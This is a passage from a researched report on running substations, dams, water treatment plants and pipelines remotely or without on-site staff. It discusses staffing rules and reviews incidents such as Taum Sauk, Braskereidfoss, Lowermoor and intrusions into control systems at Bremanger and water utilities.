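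POWERGRID says the program required staff from traditional substation operation and maintenance to learn the new technology, which is slight evidence that it retrained some operators. It doesn't say how many moved to control centres or hubs, or how many posts it left empty when people retired. Neither Mukul nor T&D India mentions redundancies or union objections. That is only weak evidence that there were none, because articles about a new control centre usually rely on what the company tells reporters.

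People still go to the substations. In the year to March 2026, the company developed a mobile app for recording substation inspections and held more than 1,250 emergency drills at substations and construction sites. It may need fewer inspections by people in future. With the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, it has patented a robot that inspects substation equipment, and it is developing another for direct-current converter halls, where strong electromagnetic fields make inspection harder.

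Reliability hasn't visibly suffered. The company's transmission system was available 99.84 percent of the time in 2025–26, almost the same as the 99.83 percent the task force reported for 2020–21. Each line tripped 0.26 times on average, down from about 0.36 in the task force's data. Better maintenance and newer equipment could explain the improvement, so it isn't evidence that remote operation made the network more reliable. These averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters, because a fire like the one at North Hyde could close an airport and barely change a national availability figure.

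### State utilities, the Philippines and China

India's state utilities are further behind, though it is hard to tell by how much. The task force wrote that very few of them operated substations remotely, but its table lists 13 of 19 as doing so. One of the 13 is Madhya Pradesh's transmission company, which began operating its conventional open-air substations remotely two years later, according to Power Peak Digest's *MPPTCL begins remote monitoring of substations* (2025). A "yes" in the table may mean a single site, or equipment that could be operated remotely but isn't. The task force wanted remote operation within two to three years in cities and three to five in rural areas.

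Madhya Pradesh has chosen a simpler arrangement than POWERGRID's. Operators at a substation in Jabalpur also control the nearby Madhotal substation, and the company plans to convert three more old sites. If crews also travel from Jabalpur, they could reach Madhotal much sooner than crews from a POWERGRID hub could reach a distant site. But the arrangement would eliminate fewer jobs, because each group of substations would still need one with staff.

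In Telangana, a distribution company has begun removing operators from the smaller substations that supply towns and villages. Telangana Today's *Unmanned Sub-stations* (2024) described plans for trials at two sites. Telangana Today's *Warangal gets two unmanned power substations* reported that the first two were in the neighbouring cities of Hanamkonda and Warangal, and that the company planned to convert about 20. A control room in Hanamkonda runs them and, when something breaks, alerts the local assistant engineer, who goes out with a team. The company's managing director gave the reasons as fewer human errors, faster repairs and less danger to workers, and did not mention a staff shortage.

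The first unstaffed substation in Iloilo City in the Philippines seems to be new, so it may never have had operators to remove. The local distributor, MORE Power, announced it in May 2026 and runs it from a control centre, with guards around its substations, according to Manila Bulletin's *Iloilo City power utility introduces first unmanned substation* (2026). The project manager argued simply that Iloilo should use the technology because other places already do. A utility that builds this way never creates the on-site jobs, so the change won't appear in records of job losses.

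State Grid Corporation of China, which supplies most of the country, has run most of its substations without resident operators for years. In the early 2010s it moved the monitoring of substation alarms into the dispatch centres that balance the grid. Around 2021 it began moving this work to separate centralised control stations (*jikongzhan*) under the departments that maintain the equipment. Staff at each station monitor many substations, and maintenance teams travel to them for inspections and for switching that still needs someone on site. The people who see an alarm now belong to the same organisation as the people who visit the equipment, which should make it easier to send someone to check.

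## Hydropower plants and dams run from a distance

Hydropower suited remote operation early because the machines are simple to start and stop. A control system opens the gates that let water into the turbine, waits for the generator to match the grid's frequency, and closes a breaker. There is no furnace to light or steam to raise, so a plant can go from standstill to full output in a few minutes. By about 1920, American companies were running small hydropower plants with relays much like those in the first automatic substations.

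Remote locations gave companies another reason to move operators out of hydropower plants. A plant has to be where the water falls, often in mountains far from any town, and a company that wanted operators there day and night had to house them and their families. Wind and solar farms are scattered too, but companies mostly ran those without on-site operators from the start.

When a hydropower plant on a river shuts down, the water keeps arriving, and a person or a machine has to let it past. Substations don't carry this risk, because once relays have tripped every breaker, the equipment is dead and most of the danger is over.

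### A Norwegian producer's two control rooms

Hafslund Eco, Norway's second-largest power producer, has more than 80 power stations and two control rooms, in Lillehammer and Gol. About 220 of its 440 employees work in operations, according to Hafslund Eco Vannkraft's *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023), which includes a report by the consultancy DNV. Keeping one operator on duty around the clock at each of 80 stations would take about 400 employees, nearly as many as the whole company has. In its Sør-Østerdal area, 19 people operate and maintain seven stations and nine dams, and staffing each station this way would take 35 more. Remote operation probably replaced fewer operators than these figures suggest, since many small stations may never have had one at night.

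Hafslund Eco also describes a case where it increased staffing. In 1992, a risk analysis recommended improvements at Braskereidfoss, a dam and power station on the Glomma river. The company says its most important step since then was switching to a control room staffed 24 hours a day. Before that, the control room was evidently unstaffed for part of the day.

At about midnight on 9 August 2023, while Storm Hans was flooding much of the region, workers checked Braskereidfoss, telephoned the control room and moved on to other sites. The river then rose quickly. An operator in Lillehammer would normally have opened the floodgates, but the night staff were handling critical situations elsewhere and missed several high-water alarms among the many on their screens. DNV assumed that they were also tired, because their rota included two 16-hour shifts with eight hours' rest in between.

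At about 6:20 a.m. the control room called out a crew, who arrived 25 minutes later. Water was already pouring over the gates. It had flooded the gatehouses and disabled the motors, so the crew couldn't open the gates. The 1992 analysis had warned that water this high would also make it impossible to crank them by hand. The embankment beside the power station gave way at 4:30 p.m. Nobody was hurt.

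A 25-minute journey would probably have been short enough if the call had come a few hours earlier. Manual operation was possible only until the water reached the gatehouses, so arriving in time depended on how fast the river rose as well as on the length of the journey. Merging control rooms saves staff partly because few sites usually need attention at the same time, but a storm can make dozens need it at once.

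DNV recommended equipment that opens the floodgates automatically, so that opening them would not depend on staff. It also recommended sending alarms straight to the local staff on duty and keeping people on site throughout severe floods. Braskereidfoss already required staff on site once the river reached 1,800 cubic metres a second, but DNV wanted them there sooner.

### The false reading at Taum Sauk

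The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri never had operators overnight. It pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir when electricity is plentiful and releases it through turbines when demand is high. As the plant prepared to open in 1963, a union asked for round-the-clock operators, which would have cost about $80,000 a year. State regulators refused by three votes to one, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Concerns were raised about Taum Sauk staffing 40 years before collapse* (2007). The dissenter, William Barton, wrote that the machinery was "not so perfect that it can be expected to run by itself". He wanted to require night staff at least until experience showed that the plant could run safely without them.

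The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the Taum Sauk plant, investigated after the plant's reservoir failed on 14 December 2005. According to its *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), a dispatcher in St. Louis decided when to pump, and operators at the Osage plant, about 120 miles from Taum Sauk, started and stopped the pumps over a microwave link. The utility AmerenUE owned both plants.

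The upper reservoir had no spillway, the channel through which most dams safely release excess water. No river flowed into it, so only rain or the pumps could overfill it. The designers relied on automatic controls to stop the pumps in time.

Those controls depended on pressure sensors in a plastic pipe running down the inside of the reservoir. The system added the depth of water above the sensors to their assumed elevation of 1,500 feet above sea level. With 96 feet of water above the sensors, the display read 1,596 feet, the normal full level. If the pipe bent and lifted the sensors by four feet, only 92 feet of water remained above them, and the display read 1,592 feet although the water level hadn't changed.

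AmerenUE had lined the reservoir with a plastic membrane in 2004 to stop leaks, and the designers didn't want to put bolts through it. They tied the pipes to steel cables, but the fasteners later failed. In early October 2005 staff saw that the pipes had bowed and realised that the readings were too low. They lowered the level at which the last pump would stop from 1,596 to 1,594 feet. The lowest part of the reservoir wall was at 1,597 feet, so the new setting allowed for an error of up to three feet.

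From then on, staff compared the reading with the actual water level only once a week, according to FERC's *Instrumentation and Controls*, a chapter of the same investigation. They had the repair parts by late November but had trouble booking a diver, and put the work off until spring.

Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps whatever the pressure sensors showed. Each was a simple electrical contact that closed a circuit when water touched it. In the original design either probe could stop the pumps, and both were at least nine inches below the lowest part of the wall. FERC's *Event Chronology* shows how AmerenUE and its contractors undid this protection:

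- On 30 November 2004 a probe stopped a pump when the display read only 1,595 feet. The next day a contractor's engineer raised the probes and programmed a one-minute delay, to prevent false alarms.
- In February 2005 he changed the program so that both probes had to be wet before the pumps would stop. He had made this change to the probes that guard against too little water, and said he did the same to the upper ones for consistency.
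- On 30 September 2005 staff found both probes higher than the lowest part of the wall. Nobody moved them.

The company had no formal procedure for approving or testing such changes. A misspelled label in the program would also have kept one of the two pumps from responding to the probes, but that pump had already stopped when the reservoir overflowed.

| Upper reservoir, 14 December 2005 | Feet above sea level |
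|---|---|
| Level on the display when the last pump stopped | 1,593.7 |
| Level at which the last pump would stop automatically | 1,594.0 |
| Normal full level | 1,596.0 |
| Lowest part of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Lower backup probe | 1,597.4 |
| Upper backup probe | 1,597.7 |
| Actual level, as later estimated | About 1,597.7 |

The control room had one good clue during the night. At 11:20 p.m. the displayed level fell by a foot and a half within a minute, while both pumps were pushing water into the reservoir. Over the next 20 minutes it rose about one foot when it should have risen about three. The system recorded these readings but had no alarm for implausible levels.

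One pump stopped automatically at about 4:40 a.m., and the Osage operator stopped the other at about 5:15, just short of the automatic limit, as instructed by staff in St. Louis. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent study for FERC, put the actual water level about four feet above the reading. The upper probe was at or just above the water, so the backup system neither stopped the pump nor raised an alarm.

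Water running over the wall washed away the rock beneath it, and the side of the reservoir collapsed at about the time the last pump stopped. More than a billion gallons poured down the mountain within about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed the home of a state park's superintendent and seriously injured his family.

The display showed the reservoir dropping 45 feet in the first ten minutes. The Osage operator logged abnormal readings at 5:38, about 22 minutes after the level began to fall, and called the plant superintendent at 5:40. A minute later the county's emergency line received a call about water on the highway. By 6:00 the superintendent had confirmed that the water below the powerhouse was muddy, but the reservoir was already empty.

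### What somebody at the reservoir could have seen

Thomas Voss, AmerenUE's chief executive, argued in 2007 that staff on site probably couldn't have prevented the disaster. He said that the misplaced sensors would have misled them too, that nobody could see the whole reservoir at once, and that the failure was over in about ten minutes.

His timing of the overflow was about right. With one pump running, the level rose by a foot every 14 to 18 minutes, so the water took roughly 10 to 13 minutes to climb from the lowest part of the wall to its peak. It was dark, with rain and light snow. A night operator would probably have been in the powerhouse at the bottom of the mountain, looking at the same wrong reading as the operators at Osage.

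An employee sent up to check the water would have had about half an hour to notice the problem, from when the level passed its normal maximum until the last pump stopped. AmerenUE had painted marks on the lining that showed the true level. The error was already present a day earlier. Hendron and colleagues found that at 5:50 a.m. on 13 December, a gauge in the powerhouse read 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir's own sensors. Anyone who compared the painted marks with the display that morning could have seen the difference, so a daily check might have been enough to catch it.

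A worker on site had noticed an earlier overflow. On the morning of 25 September 2005, as the remains of Hurricane Rita passed over, Ronald Robbs visited the reservoir and saw waves coming over the wall. He went down to the plant, phoned Osage and told the operator to start the generators, which would lower the water. The operator first asked the plant superintendent to confirm. The first generator started at 11:03, by FERC's estimate half an hour to an hour after Robbs saw the waves.

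That was fast enough in September, when the water only cut gullies up to a foot deep at the base of the wall, but the same chain of calls would have taken too long in December. An employee who discovered the overflow as it began would have had to stop the pump from the plant without waiting for permission from Osage or St. Louis.

The cost of night staff looks small in hindsight. Allowing for inflation, $80,000 in 1963 was worth about $510,000 in 2005, so 42 years of night staff would have cost around $21 million. AmerenUE's federal fine alone was $15 million, and rebuilding the reservoir cost hundreds of millions. But the comparison supports the union's case only if the staff's duties had included going up to look at the water. Otherwise, the company might have paid for the night shifts and still lost the reservoir.

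### The open valve at Bremanger

On 7 April 2025 an intruder took control of a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and opened a valve fully. Water flowed out at about 500 litres a second for four hours before anyone noticed and stopped it.

That comes to 7.2 million litres (500 litres per second × 14,400 seconds), or about three Olympic swimming pools. At its peak, the Taum Sauk flood released more than that every second.

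The dam's owner, Breivika Eiendom, said in June 2025 that the intruder had probably got in through an internet-accessible control panel with a weak password. According to the company, the valve released 497 litres a second more than the required minimum, which is about 2.5 percent of the roughly 20,000 litres a second the riverbed could carry. The dam was undamaged, and no electricity customers were at risk because it supplies a fish farm rather than a power station.

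Closing the valve might have done more harm by leaving too little water in the river below. The dam holds back a lake called Risevatnet. NVE, Norway's water and energy regulator, had licensed a company to use a lake of that name, apparently the same one, for fish farming on condition that it kept a minimum flow in the river below. In September 2017 the river ran dry for more than two hours, and NVE fined the company 400,000 kroner.

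The owner's account covers how the intruder got in and what happened to the water, while claims about who was responsible came from other sources. *Norway confirms dam intrusion by Pro-Russian hackers* (Paganini, 2025) reports that a three-minute video of the dam's control panel, bearing the watermark of a pro-Russian group, appeared on Telegram, and that Norwegian police confirmed the intrusion in June. The video is good evidence that the group had access to the panel or to somebody who did, but the watermark can't show who directed the group, if anyone did.

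In August Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's security service, publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers and said such operations aimed to cause fear and chaos. *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (Adomaitis and Fouché, 2025) reports that the Russian embassy called her statement unfounded and politically motivated. The headline refers to Russian hackers, but Gangås's quoted words are "pro-Russian cyber actors", which leaves open whether the Russian state was involved. Neither article describes any technical evidence for the attribution. For other dam owners, the weak password matters more than who the attackers were, because almost anyone could have got in.

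### Catching a false reading or a false command

Nobody was on site to see the water at either Taum Sauk or Bremanger. At Taum Sauk the operators could have stopped the pumps at any time, but a false reading gave them no reason to. At Bremanger the equipment carried out a command that the owner's staff had not sent.

The two failures would have required different responses from a person on site. Someone who discovers a false reading can tell the control room, which still controls the equipment and can act if there is enough time. A false command may require a local override, because an intruder with access to the control panel could send the command again. At a small valve, the override could be a handwheel and a switch that disconnects the remote control.

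Occasional visits are also much better at catching lasting errors than brief intrusions. The sensors at Taum Sauk were wrong by about four feet for at least a day, so one visit a day could have revealed the problem. At Bremanger, a daily visit at a random hour would have had about a one in six chance of falling in the four hours the valve was open.

Better software could have detected both problems without anyone on site. An alarm that sounded if the reservoir level fell while the pumps were running would have alerted Osage almost six hours before the reservoir failed, and FERC thought this might have led an operator to investigate. At Bremanger, an automatic text message whenever the valve moved could have alerted the owner within minutes, provided the intruder couldn't turn it off from the same panel.

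The size of the equipment made the biggest difference to the damage. No command could have made the Bremanger valve release much more than half a cubic metre a second. Taum Sauk's pumps could keep adding water to a reservoir that had no safe way to release it. The rebuilt reservoir, which went into service in 2010, has a spillway that works even if every sensor is wrong and nobody is monitoring the reservoir.

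## Water treatment plants without staff on every shift

A drinking-water plant can usually stop for a few hours without customers noticing, because it keeps treated water in storage tanks. That makes it easier to leave unstaffed than a hydropower plant on a river, where the water keeps arriving. Wastewater plants can't stop as easily either, because sewage keeps flowing in. But a drinking-water plant can do harm even while every pump is running normally. If it sends out water with too little chlorine or too much of another chemical, people may drink it before anyone has tested it.

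American plants had much larger crews in the 1970s, when they had little or no automation. Utilities cut the crews to minimum levels in the 1990s, during a national push for privatisation, according to the engineering consultancy Brown and Caldwell. Some have since reduced them further. The consultancy says these utilities want to save money, but also that certified operators are scarce and fewer people will work shifts. It describes wastewater plants that treat 30 to 40 million gallons a day with one operator on shift, and a 20-million-gallon plant that can run largely unattended outside peak times. It warns that automation is expensive to install and maintain, and that running a plant unattended is riskier.

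### What the states require

US states set most of the rules on how long a plant can run without an operator. Under federal guidelines from 1999, a drinking-water plant should have a certified operator available on every shift, but an operator can be available without being on site.

In South Carolina, an operator with the right certificate must be present whenever a plant that treats river or lake water is producing water for the public, according to the state Department of Health and Environmental Control's *Requirements for Facility Operation/Operator of Grade at Wastewater Treatment Facilities* (2020). The department wrote this memo to correct many plant owners' belief that a trainee could run the plant while a licensed operator supervised by telephone or radio.

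Even under this rule, a plant that can make a day's water in eight hours doesn't need staff around the clock. It can shut down for the other 16 hours and supply customers from storage. With the allowances for absence used earlier, staffing one eight-hour shift every day takes about 1.7 employees, compared with five for 24-hour staffing. The rule costs the most for plants that must run day and night to meet demand.

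The same department is much less strict about groundwater, which is usually cleaner than river water and changes less from day to day. An operator must check a groundwater plant at least once a day, but can do so remotely if the department has approved the equipment in writing. An operator must normally inspect a wastewater plant daily. A permit can reduce this to once a week if the plant transmits all its operating data and either uses a simple process with little potential for toxicity or can stop its discharge when necessary.

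California Code of Regulations' *Operator Certification*, in force since October 2024, requires plants that send purified wastewater directly into the drinking supply to have a certified operator on site whenever they are running. After 12 months, the owner can apply for a waiver by showing that the plant would be just as reliable and well supervised with fewer staff or none. Under a waiver, an operator must still be able to take physical control within an hour, or sooner if the plant's operating plan says so. No plant could have completed the 12 months before October 2025.

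The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation* allows any drinking-water plant to run unattended if the network stores enough water to give staff time to fix a problem. Stricter conditions apply to plants that remove contaminants that can make people ill quickly, such as bacteria. Their owners must install alarms for problems including pump failures, floods, intruders and wrong chemical doses, and provide a manual override for every function. The controls must have a battery, operators must be on call, and an operator must visit every day.

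A Wisconsin plant that uses surface water must also run under SCADA control for a six-month trial. The owner then gives the state a list of all the alarms from the trial and asks for permission to leave the plant unattended. The list shows how often the automatic system needed a person. William Barton, the dissenting regulator at Taum Sauk, had wanted a similar trial there.

Nebraska Administrative Code (2019) allows remote operation of a wastewater plant, with the state's approval, if a certified operator is less than an hour's travel away. One workstation can control several plants, but its operators then need a higher certificate. The owner must also give the state plans for staffing and for running the plant in an emergency.

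The consultancy Brown and Caldwell reports that some utilities read their state's rule as requiring a certified operator only when the plant has staff, and therefore none when it is empty. It thinks this is clearly not the rule's intent. South Carolina's wording prevents this reading for surface water plants by requiring an operator whenever the plant produces water.

### Florida's draft definition of "onsite"

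Florida has drafted a rule that would count remote operators of distributed wastewater treatment units as "onsite." These units are small closed tanks that treat sewage where people produce it and can replace septic tanks. The Florida Department of Environmental Protection's *Treatment Plant Classification and Staffing* defines operating such a unit "onsite" as actively controlling it through an electronic system. For ordinary treatment plants, the word would still mean being at the plant.

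Under the draft, a licensed operator would have to check each unit through the electronic system at least twice a week, once on a weekday and once at the weekend. If someone had to go to the tank to deal with a fault, the owner would have 24 hours to respond. That person could be unlicensed if a licensed operator supervised remotely, much like the arrangement South Carolina rejected for its larger plants. The draft also appears to remove a requirement for a licensed operator to staff the remote control centre around the clock.

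Florida doesn't seem to have adopted the definition. The effective date is blank in both the draft and the Florida Department of Environmental Protection's companion draft on wastewater facilities. *Scope, Intent, Purpose, and Applicability* (2016), the opening rule of the companion chapter in the Florida Administrative Code, was last amended in February 2016, according to a privately run copy of the code. This is weak evidence, because private copies can be out of date and the state could amend one rule without amending another.

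Remote operation of these units doesn't depend on the definition, however. In 2025 the governor signed a law creating a general permit for replacing septic tanks with them, according to *A Smarter Solution for Failing Septic Tanks*, an article by the bill's sponsor in Florida Specifier. The bill defined the units as remotely operated, according to an analysis published by the Florida Senate.

The units don't replace any onsite staff, because septic tanks never had operators. They probably give household sewage more professional attention than before. The definition would matter more if Florida extended it to full-sized plants, because a plant could then meet an onsite staffing requirement with nobody there.

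| Rule | How often an operator must be there or check | Time allowed to reach the site |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, surface water | Present during production | None |
| California, wastewater purified for drinking | Always present; waiver possible after 12 months | One hour at most |
| Nebraska, remotely operated wastewater plants | Set by the plant's staffing plan | Under one hour |
| Wisconsin, plants treating fast-acting contaminants | Daily visit | No fixed limit, but stored water must last long enough |
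| South Carolina, groundwater | Daily check, in person or remotely | Not specified |
| Florida draft, small wastewater units | Two remote checks a week | 24 hours |

### What Haverhill had to change

Haverhill, a city in north-eastern Massachusetts, decided to run its water plant unattended for part of the day because it had trouble recruiting operators and its budget was shrinking as costs rose. The recruiting trouble is more direct evidence of a shortage than the national job projections, though it comes from only one employer. The plant's manager and a vice-president of Woodard & Curran, the engineering firm the city hired, described the project in *Upgrades, Operational Enhancements Ready Plant for Remote Operations* (D’Aoust and Harris, 2008), and both had an interest in presenting it as a success.

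State regulators conditionally approved the idea in 2001, but the project didn't begin until 2007. If the shortage was already serious in 2001, the city coped with it for at least six more years.

The state's most important condition was that the SCADA system automatically shut the plant down and call an operator if a chemical pump failed, the water became too cloudy or too acidic, the chlorine level was wrong, a filter malfunctioned or the power went out. Fires and intruders also had to trigger an alarm and a shutdown. The plant's old alarm dialler couldn't handle all the alarms, so the city bought new software and kept the dialler as a backup.

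The city also needed instruments to detect what an operator would have noticed. Like most plants that treat river or lake water, Haverhill's adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so it can settle. Too little leaves dirt in the water, and too much wastes the chemical and can contaminate the supply. New monitors measure the electrical charge left on particles after the coagulant goes in, and the plant now uses the readings to adjust the dose. Other new sensors measure fluoride and detect liquid on the floor around the chemical tanks.

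The plant communicated with its remote sites over leased telephone lines, which often failed and shut the plant down unnecessarily, so the city replaced them with radio. A false shutdown is more disruptive when no operator is in the building, because someone may have to drive in to check the equipment before restarting it.

The written procedures needed as much work as the equipment. The operating manual dated from the plant's construction in 1980 and was written for a plant that always had staff on site. New procedures covered starting and stopping the plant by hand, accepting chemical deliveries, preparing for an unattended period and responding to alarms. The city trained its operators in them, installed cameras and secured the entrances. In late 2008, when the plant was already running unattended part of the time, the city was still updating its emergency plan.

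D'Aoust and Harris write that operations became much more efficient and that staff gained time for preventive maintenance. They give no figures for staffing, costs or water quality before and after the change. They also don't say how many hours a day the plant ran unattended or how quickly an operator could reach it. A fair test would compare cloudiness, chlorine levels and alarms in attended and unattended hours, and the plant's instruments should have recorded most of this data.

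Leaving one post empty for eight hours every night saves 2,920 hours a year, the work of about 1.7 employees. At the median pay for water operators given earlier, that is worth about $100,000 a year before benefits. Haverhill seems to have used the time for maintenance instead of cutting jobs. WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information, reported in *Peer Use Case* (2020) that the plant had a staff of ten in August 2020 and was ready to run with only one of them on site during the pandemic. D'Aoust said that with enough chemicals and electricity "this plant will just continue to run". Without a staff count from before 2007, we can't tell whether the number of jobs fell.

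With enough storage, another option for Haverhill may have been to staff the plant for only part of the day and shut it down overnight. Haverhill produced a little over two billion gallons a year, or about 5.5 million a day, and the plant can make 12 million a day. At full output, it could make an average day's water in 11 hours. Each million gallons in storage would last a little over four hours at average demand. But demand is higher in summer, and stopping a plant every night can make it harder to keep the filters working well.

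### The wrong tank at Lowermoor

The Lowermoor works, near Camelford in Cornwall, shows what can happen when alarms go off at an unstaffed plant and nobody knows why. The works dates from 1973, and the South West Water Authority ran it at the time of the water pollution accident on 6 July 1988. It was designed to be largely automatic and was unstaffed for much of the time, according to the Committee on Toxicity's *Subgroup Report on the Lowermoor Water Pollution Incident* (2013), which draws on an inquiry completed a few weeks after the accident. The Independent's *Day that left a bitter taste in the mouth* blamed cutbacks for the absence of staff that day. Cutbacks may have made visits less frequent, but they don't explain why the works could run without staff.

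A relief driver arrived that afternoon with 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate solution, the coagulant that Lowermoor used. He didn't know the site, and nobody met him. The tanks had no labels, the same key fitted every gate, door and tank, and the site had no telephone, according to *Public Water Supply Contamination* (Marsh, 2023), a summary of the accident for chemical engineers. Between 5:03 and 5:40 p.m. the driver emptied his tanker into the chlorine contact tank instead of the storage tank.

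Lowermoor normally added small doses of aluminium sulphate at the start of treatment to make dirt clump together. The clumps then settled or stuck in the filters, taking most of the aluminium with them. The filtered water went into a contact tank, where chlorine had time to kill germs. From there it passed only through a reservoir of treated water before reaching customers.

An instrument at the inlet of the contact tank measured the water's acidity (pH) and alerted control rooms in Exeter and in Bodmin, about half an hour's drive from the works, if the pH went outside its limits. Its chart shows the water turning sharply acidic at about 5 p.m. The same thing had happened early that morning, when a pump that added lime to make the water less acidic had failed. The pH had returned to normal only at about 3 p.m., so the authority's staff understandably blamed the lime equipment again.

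Customers began to complain at about 8 p.m. that the water tasted unpleasant and felt sticky. At about 11 p.m. staff started flushing the pipes into local rivers to remove the acidic water. This drew more of the aluminium sulphate out of the works and killed fish. Nobody discovered the real cause until the morning of 8 July, when somebody noticed that the storage tank was low even though it should have been full after the delivery.

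| Time after the delivery began | Event |
|---|---|
| Within minutes | The pH in the contact tank falls sharply |
| 37 minutes | The driver finishes unloading |
| 2.5 to 3.7 hours | Aluminium leaving the works reaches its estimated peak |
| About 3 hours | Customers begin to complain |
| About 6 hours | Staff begin flushing the pipes |
| Between about 31 and 43 hours | Staff discover the mistake |

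Black & Veatch, an engineering firm that modelled the accident for the committee, estimated a peak of 325 to 472 milligrams of aluminium per litre in the water leaving the works. The lower figure is for a clean contact tank, and the higher one is for a tank with old sludge covering the bottom. Both are more than 1,600 times the guideline at the time, though that guideline was meant to prevent discoloured water and deposits in pipes, not illness. The acidic water also dissolved copper and lead from household plumbing. About 20,000 people, including holidaymakers, were in the supply area, but not all of them drank contaminated water.

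A resident operator could probably have prevented the accident by showing the driver the right tank, but so could an employee who came only for the delivery. Unloading took 37 minutes, so meeting the tanker would have taken a few hours of work at most, whereas a 24-hour post requires five full-time employees. Labels and a different lock on each tank would have cost less than either staffing option.

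Having someone on site doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake. In October 2016 an operator at a distillery in Atchison, Kansas, met a driver delivering sulphuric acid and unlocked the acid connection for him. The driver attached his hose to a similar connection nearby and pumped the acid into a tank of bleach. The mixture released a cloud of toxic gas, and more than 140 people sought medical treatment.

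Someone who reached Lowermoor soon after the pH alarm could still have limited the damage. Even at the works' estimated peak flow, which was above the normal 255 cubic metres an hour, at most about 120 kg of the 850 kg of aluminium could have left in an hour, so closing the outlet within an hour of the delivery would have kept roughly 85 percent or more inside the works. An operator who met Nebraska's or California's one-hour limit would have arrived in time, but would also have had to recognise that the lime pump wasn't to blame. Nobody had told the control rooms that a tanker had just unloaded, but a glance at the storage tank would have shown that the delivery had gone elsewhere.

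Automation could have achieved much the same result without a correct diagnosis. Haverhill's plant has to shut down whenever the pH is out of range, whatever the reason. The Lowermoor works kept running, although stopping the flow of water into the contact tank would probably have kept most of the chemical in the tank.

The water authority was also slow to admit the mistake. Cornwall and Isles of Scilly Health Authority's *The Lowermoor Water Incident* records that on 7 July an officer of the water authority blamed a lime pump. On 12 July, four days after staff had found the real cause, the water authority told health officials that there had been a brief rise in aluminium and that the incident was over. The health authority did not get confirmation of what had happened until 8 August. The public did not learn the cause for 16 days, according to The Independent's *South West Water Authority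 criticised over 'poisoning'*, and the full story came out on 15 August. More staff at the works might have discovered the mistake sooner, but they would not have made the water authority quicker to admit it.

The health effects remain in dispute. The committee thought the water probably caused short-term stomach and bowel symptoms but was unlikely to have caused lasting harm. It recommended further study of people who had been infants or not yet born at the time. According to BBC News' *Camelford water poisoning*, a coroner had said in 2012 that the contamination may have contributed to the death of Carole Cross, who had lived in the area, and the town's former MP called the committee's conclusion a "bitter disappointment". The court fined the water authority £1,000 and ordered it to pay £25,000 in costs. Prosecutors had to use the law of public nuisance because supplying water unfit to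 drink was not yet an offence.

### Manual operation after a cyberattack

Remote access lets an operator respond to an alarm from home, but it also gives intruders a possible way in. Haverhill's operators connect through the city's network over an encrypted link, which reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. If an intruder or a faulty program takes over the controls, people who can run the plant by hand become much more valuable.

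In February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, watched the cursor move across his screen and raise the dose of sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He changed it back at once. The county sheriff described the change as an intrusion, but the city manager at the time later said that an employee had probably made it by mistake. Either way, the operator could reverse it because he was watching the screen, and someone watching the same screen from another building could have done the same.

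Early on Sunday 22 September 2024, somebody attacked the water treatment plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, a city of about 12,000 people. The attack disabled the plant's control systems and came with a ransom request, according to the law firm Katten's *Hackers Attack Water Treatment Plant in Arkansas City Prompting Federal Investigation*. The plant switched to manual operation. The city manager, Randy Frazer, said that the water was completely safe and service had not been disrupted, according to WaterWorld's *Arkansas City water treatment facility faces cybersecurity incident* (2024).

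Accounts differ on whether the city had to switch to manual operation. Frazer said that it had switched "out of caution", and WaterISAC's *Incident Awareness* (2024) also called the switch a precaution and said that ransomware was suspected. SecurityWeek's *Kansas Water Facility Switches to Manual Operations Following Cyberattack* reported that the attack had forced the change. If the control systems were down, as Frazer also said, the plant could have kept running only with people operating it by hand.

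Nobody seems to have published who those people were, how many were needed, or whether any were in the plant when the attack began. They were probably the city's own operators, since few outsiders would know the equipment well enough to take over at short notice. The water supply was never interrupted, so somebody could run the plant by hand. That doesn't prove a plant needs staff on every shift, because stored water could have supplied the city while an operator drove in.

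Unstaffed water sites can also switch to manual operation if workers can reach them. In November 2023 intruders disabled a controller at a water-pressure booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. An alarm alerted the local water authority. Its workers took the controller out of service and ran the pumps by hand, and the water supply continued.

Keeping a plant in manual operation takes more people than switching it to manual. Staffing one post around the clock requires 14 twelve-hour shifts a week, so four operators would each work three or four. Haverhill's ten employees could probably do that for several weeks, if enough of them are qualified. A utility with two operators who normally work days could do it for only a few days without help.

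Manual operation is harder to staff when one operator runs several plants, as Nebraska allows. That operator can control all of them from one workstation but can run only one at a time by hand. If an attack disabled the workstation, the utility would need a qualified person at each plant that couldn't safely run unattended or shut down. Nebraska's required emergency plan should therefore name those people, and the state could test the plan by asking an owner to run all its plants manually on the same day.

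## Pipelines run from a few control rooms

A pipeline is harder to run by hand than a waterworks, because operators have to coordinate its stations over hundreds of miles. It is also easier to stop, because the contents of an intact pipeline stay where they are once the pumps are off. Stopping is therefore usually the safe choice for a controller who doesn't understand what the screen shows. In 2010 the Canadian company Enbridge restarted a broken oil pipeline twice because its control room had misread the alarms. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline stopped its whole system in about 15 minutes and took more than five days to restart it.

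### One controller, four pipelines

Oil loses pressure to friction as it moves, so a long pipeline needs a pump station every few dozen miles. In the early twentieth century each station had a crew, who tended steam or diesel engines and often lived beside them. A dispatcher gave orders by telegraph or telephone, and the crew started the pumps, read the gauges and reported back. Electric pumps needed much less tending, and about the middle of the century companies began to run stations remotely. The crews left for much the same reason as the attendants at railway substations.

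Enbridge runs its oil pipelines, including 1,900 miles (about 3,100 km) in the US, from a single control room in Edmonton, Alberta. In July 2010, each shift had 22 controllers, two shift leads to supervise them and one analyst to interpret leak alarms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Marshall spill, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). The controller in charge of Line 6B, which runs 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, also handled three other pipelines.

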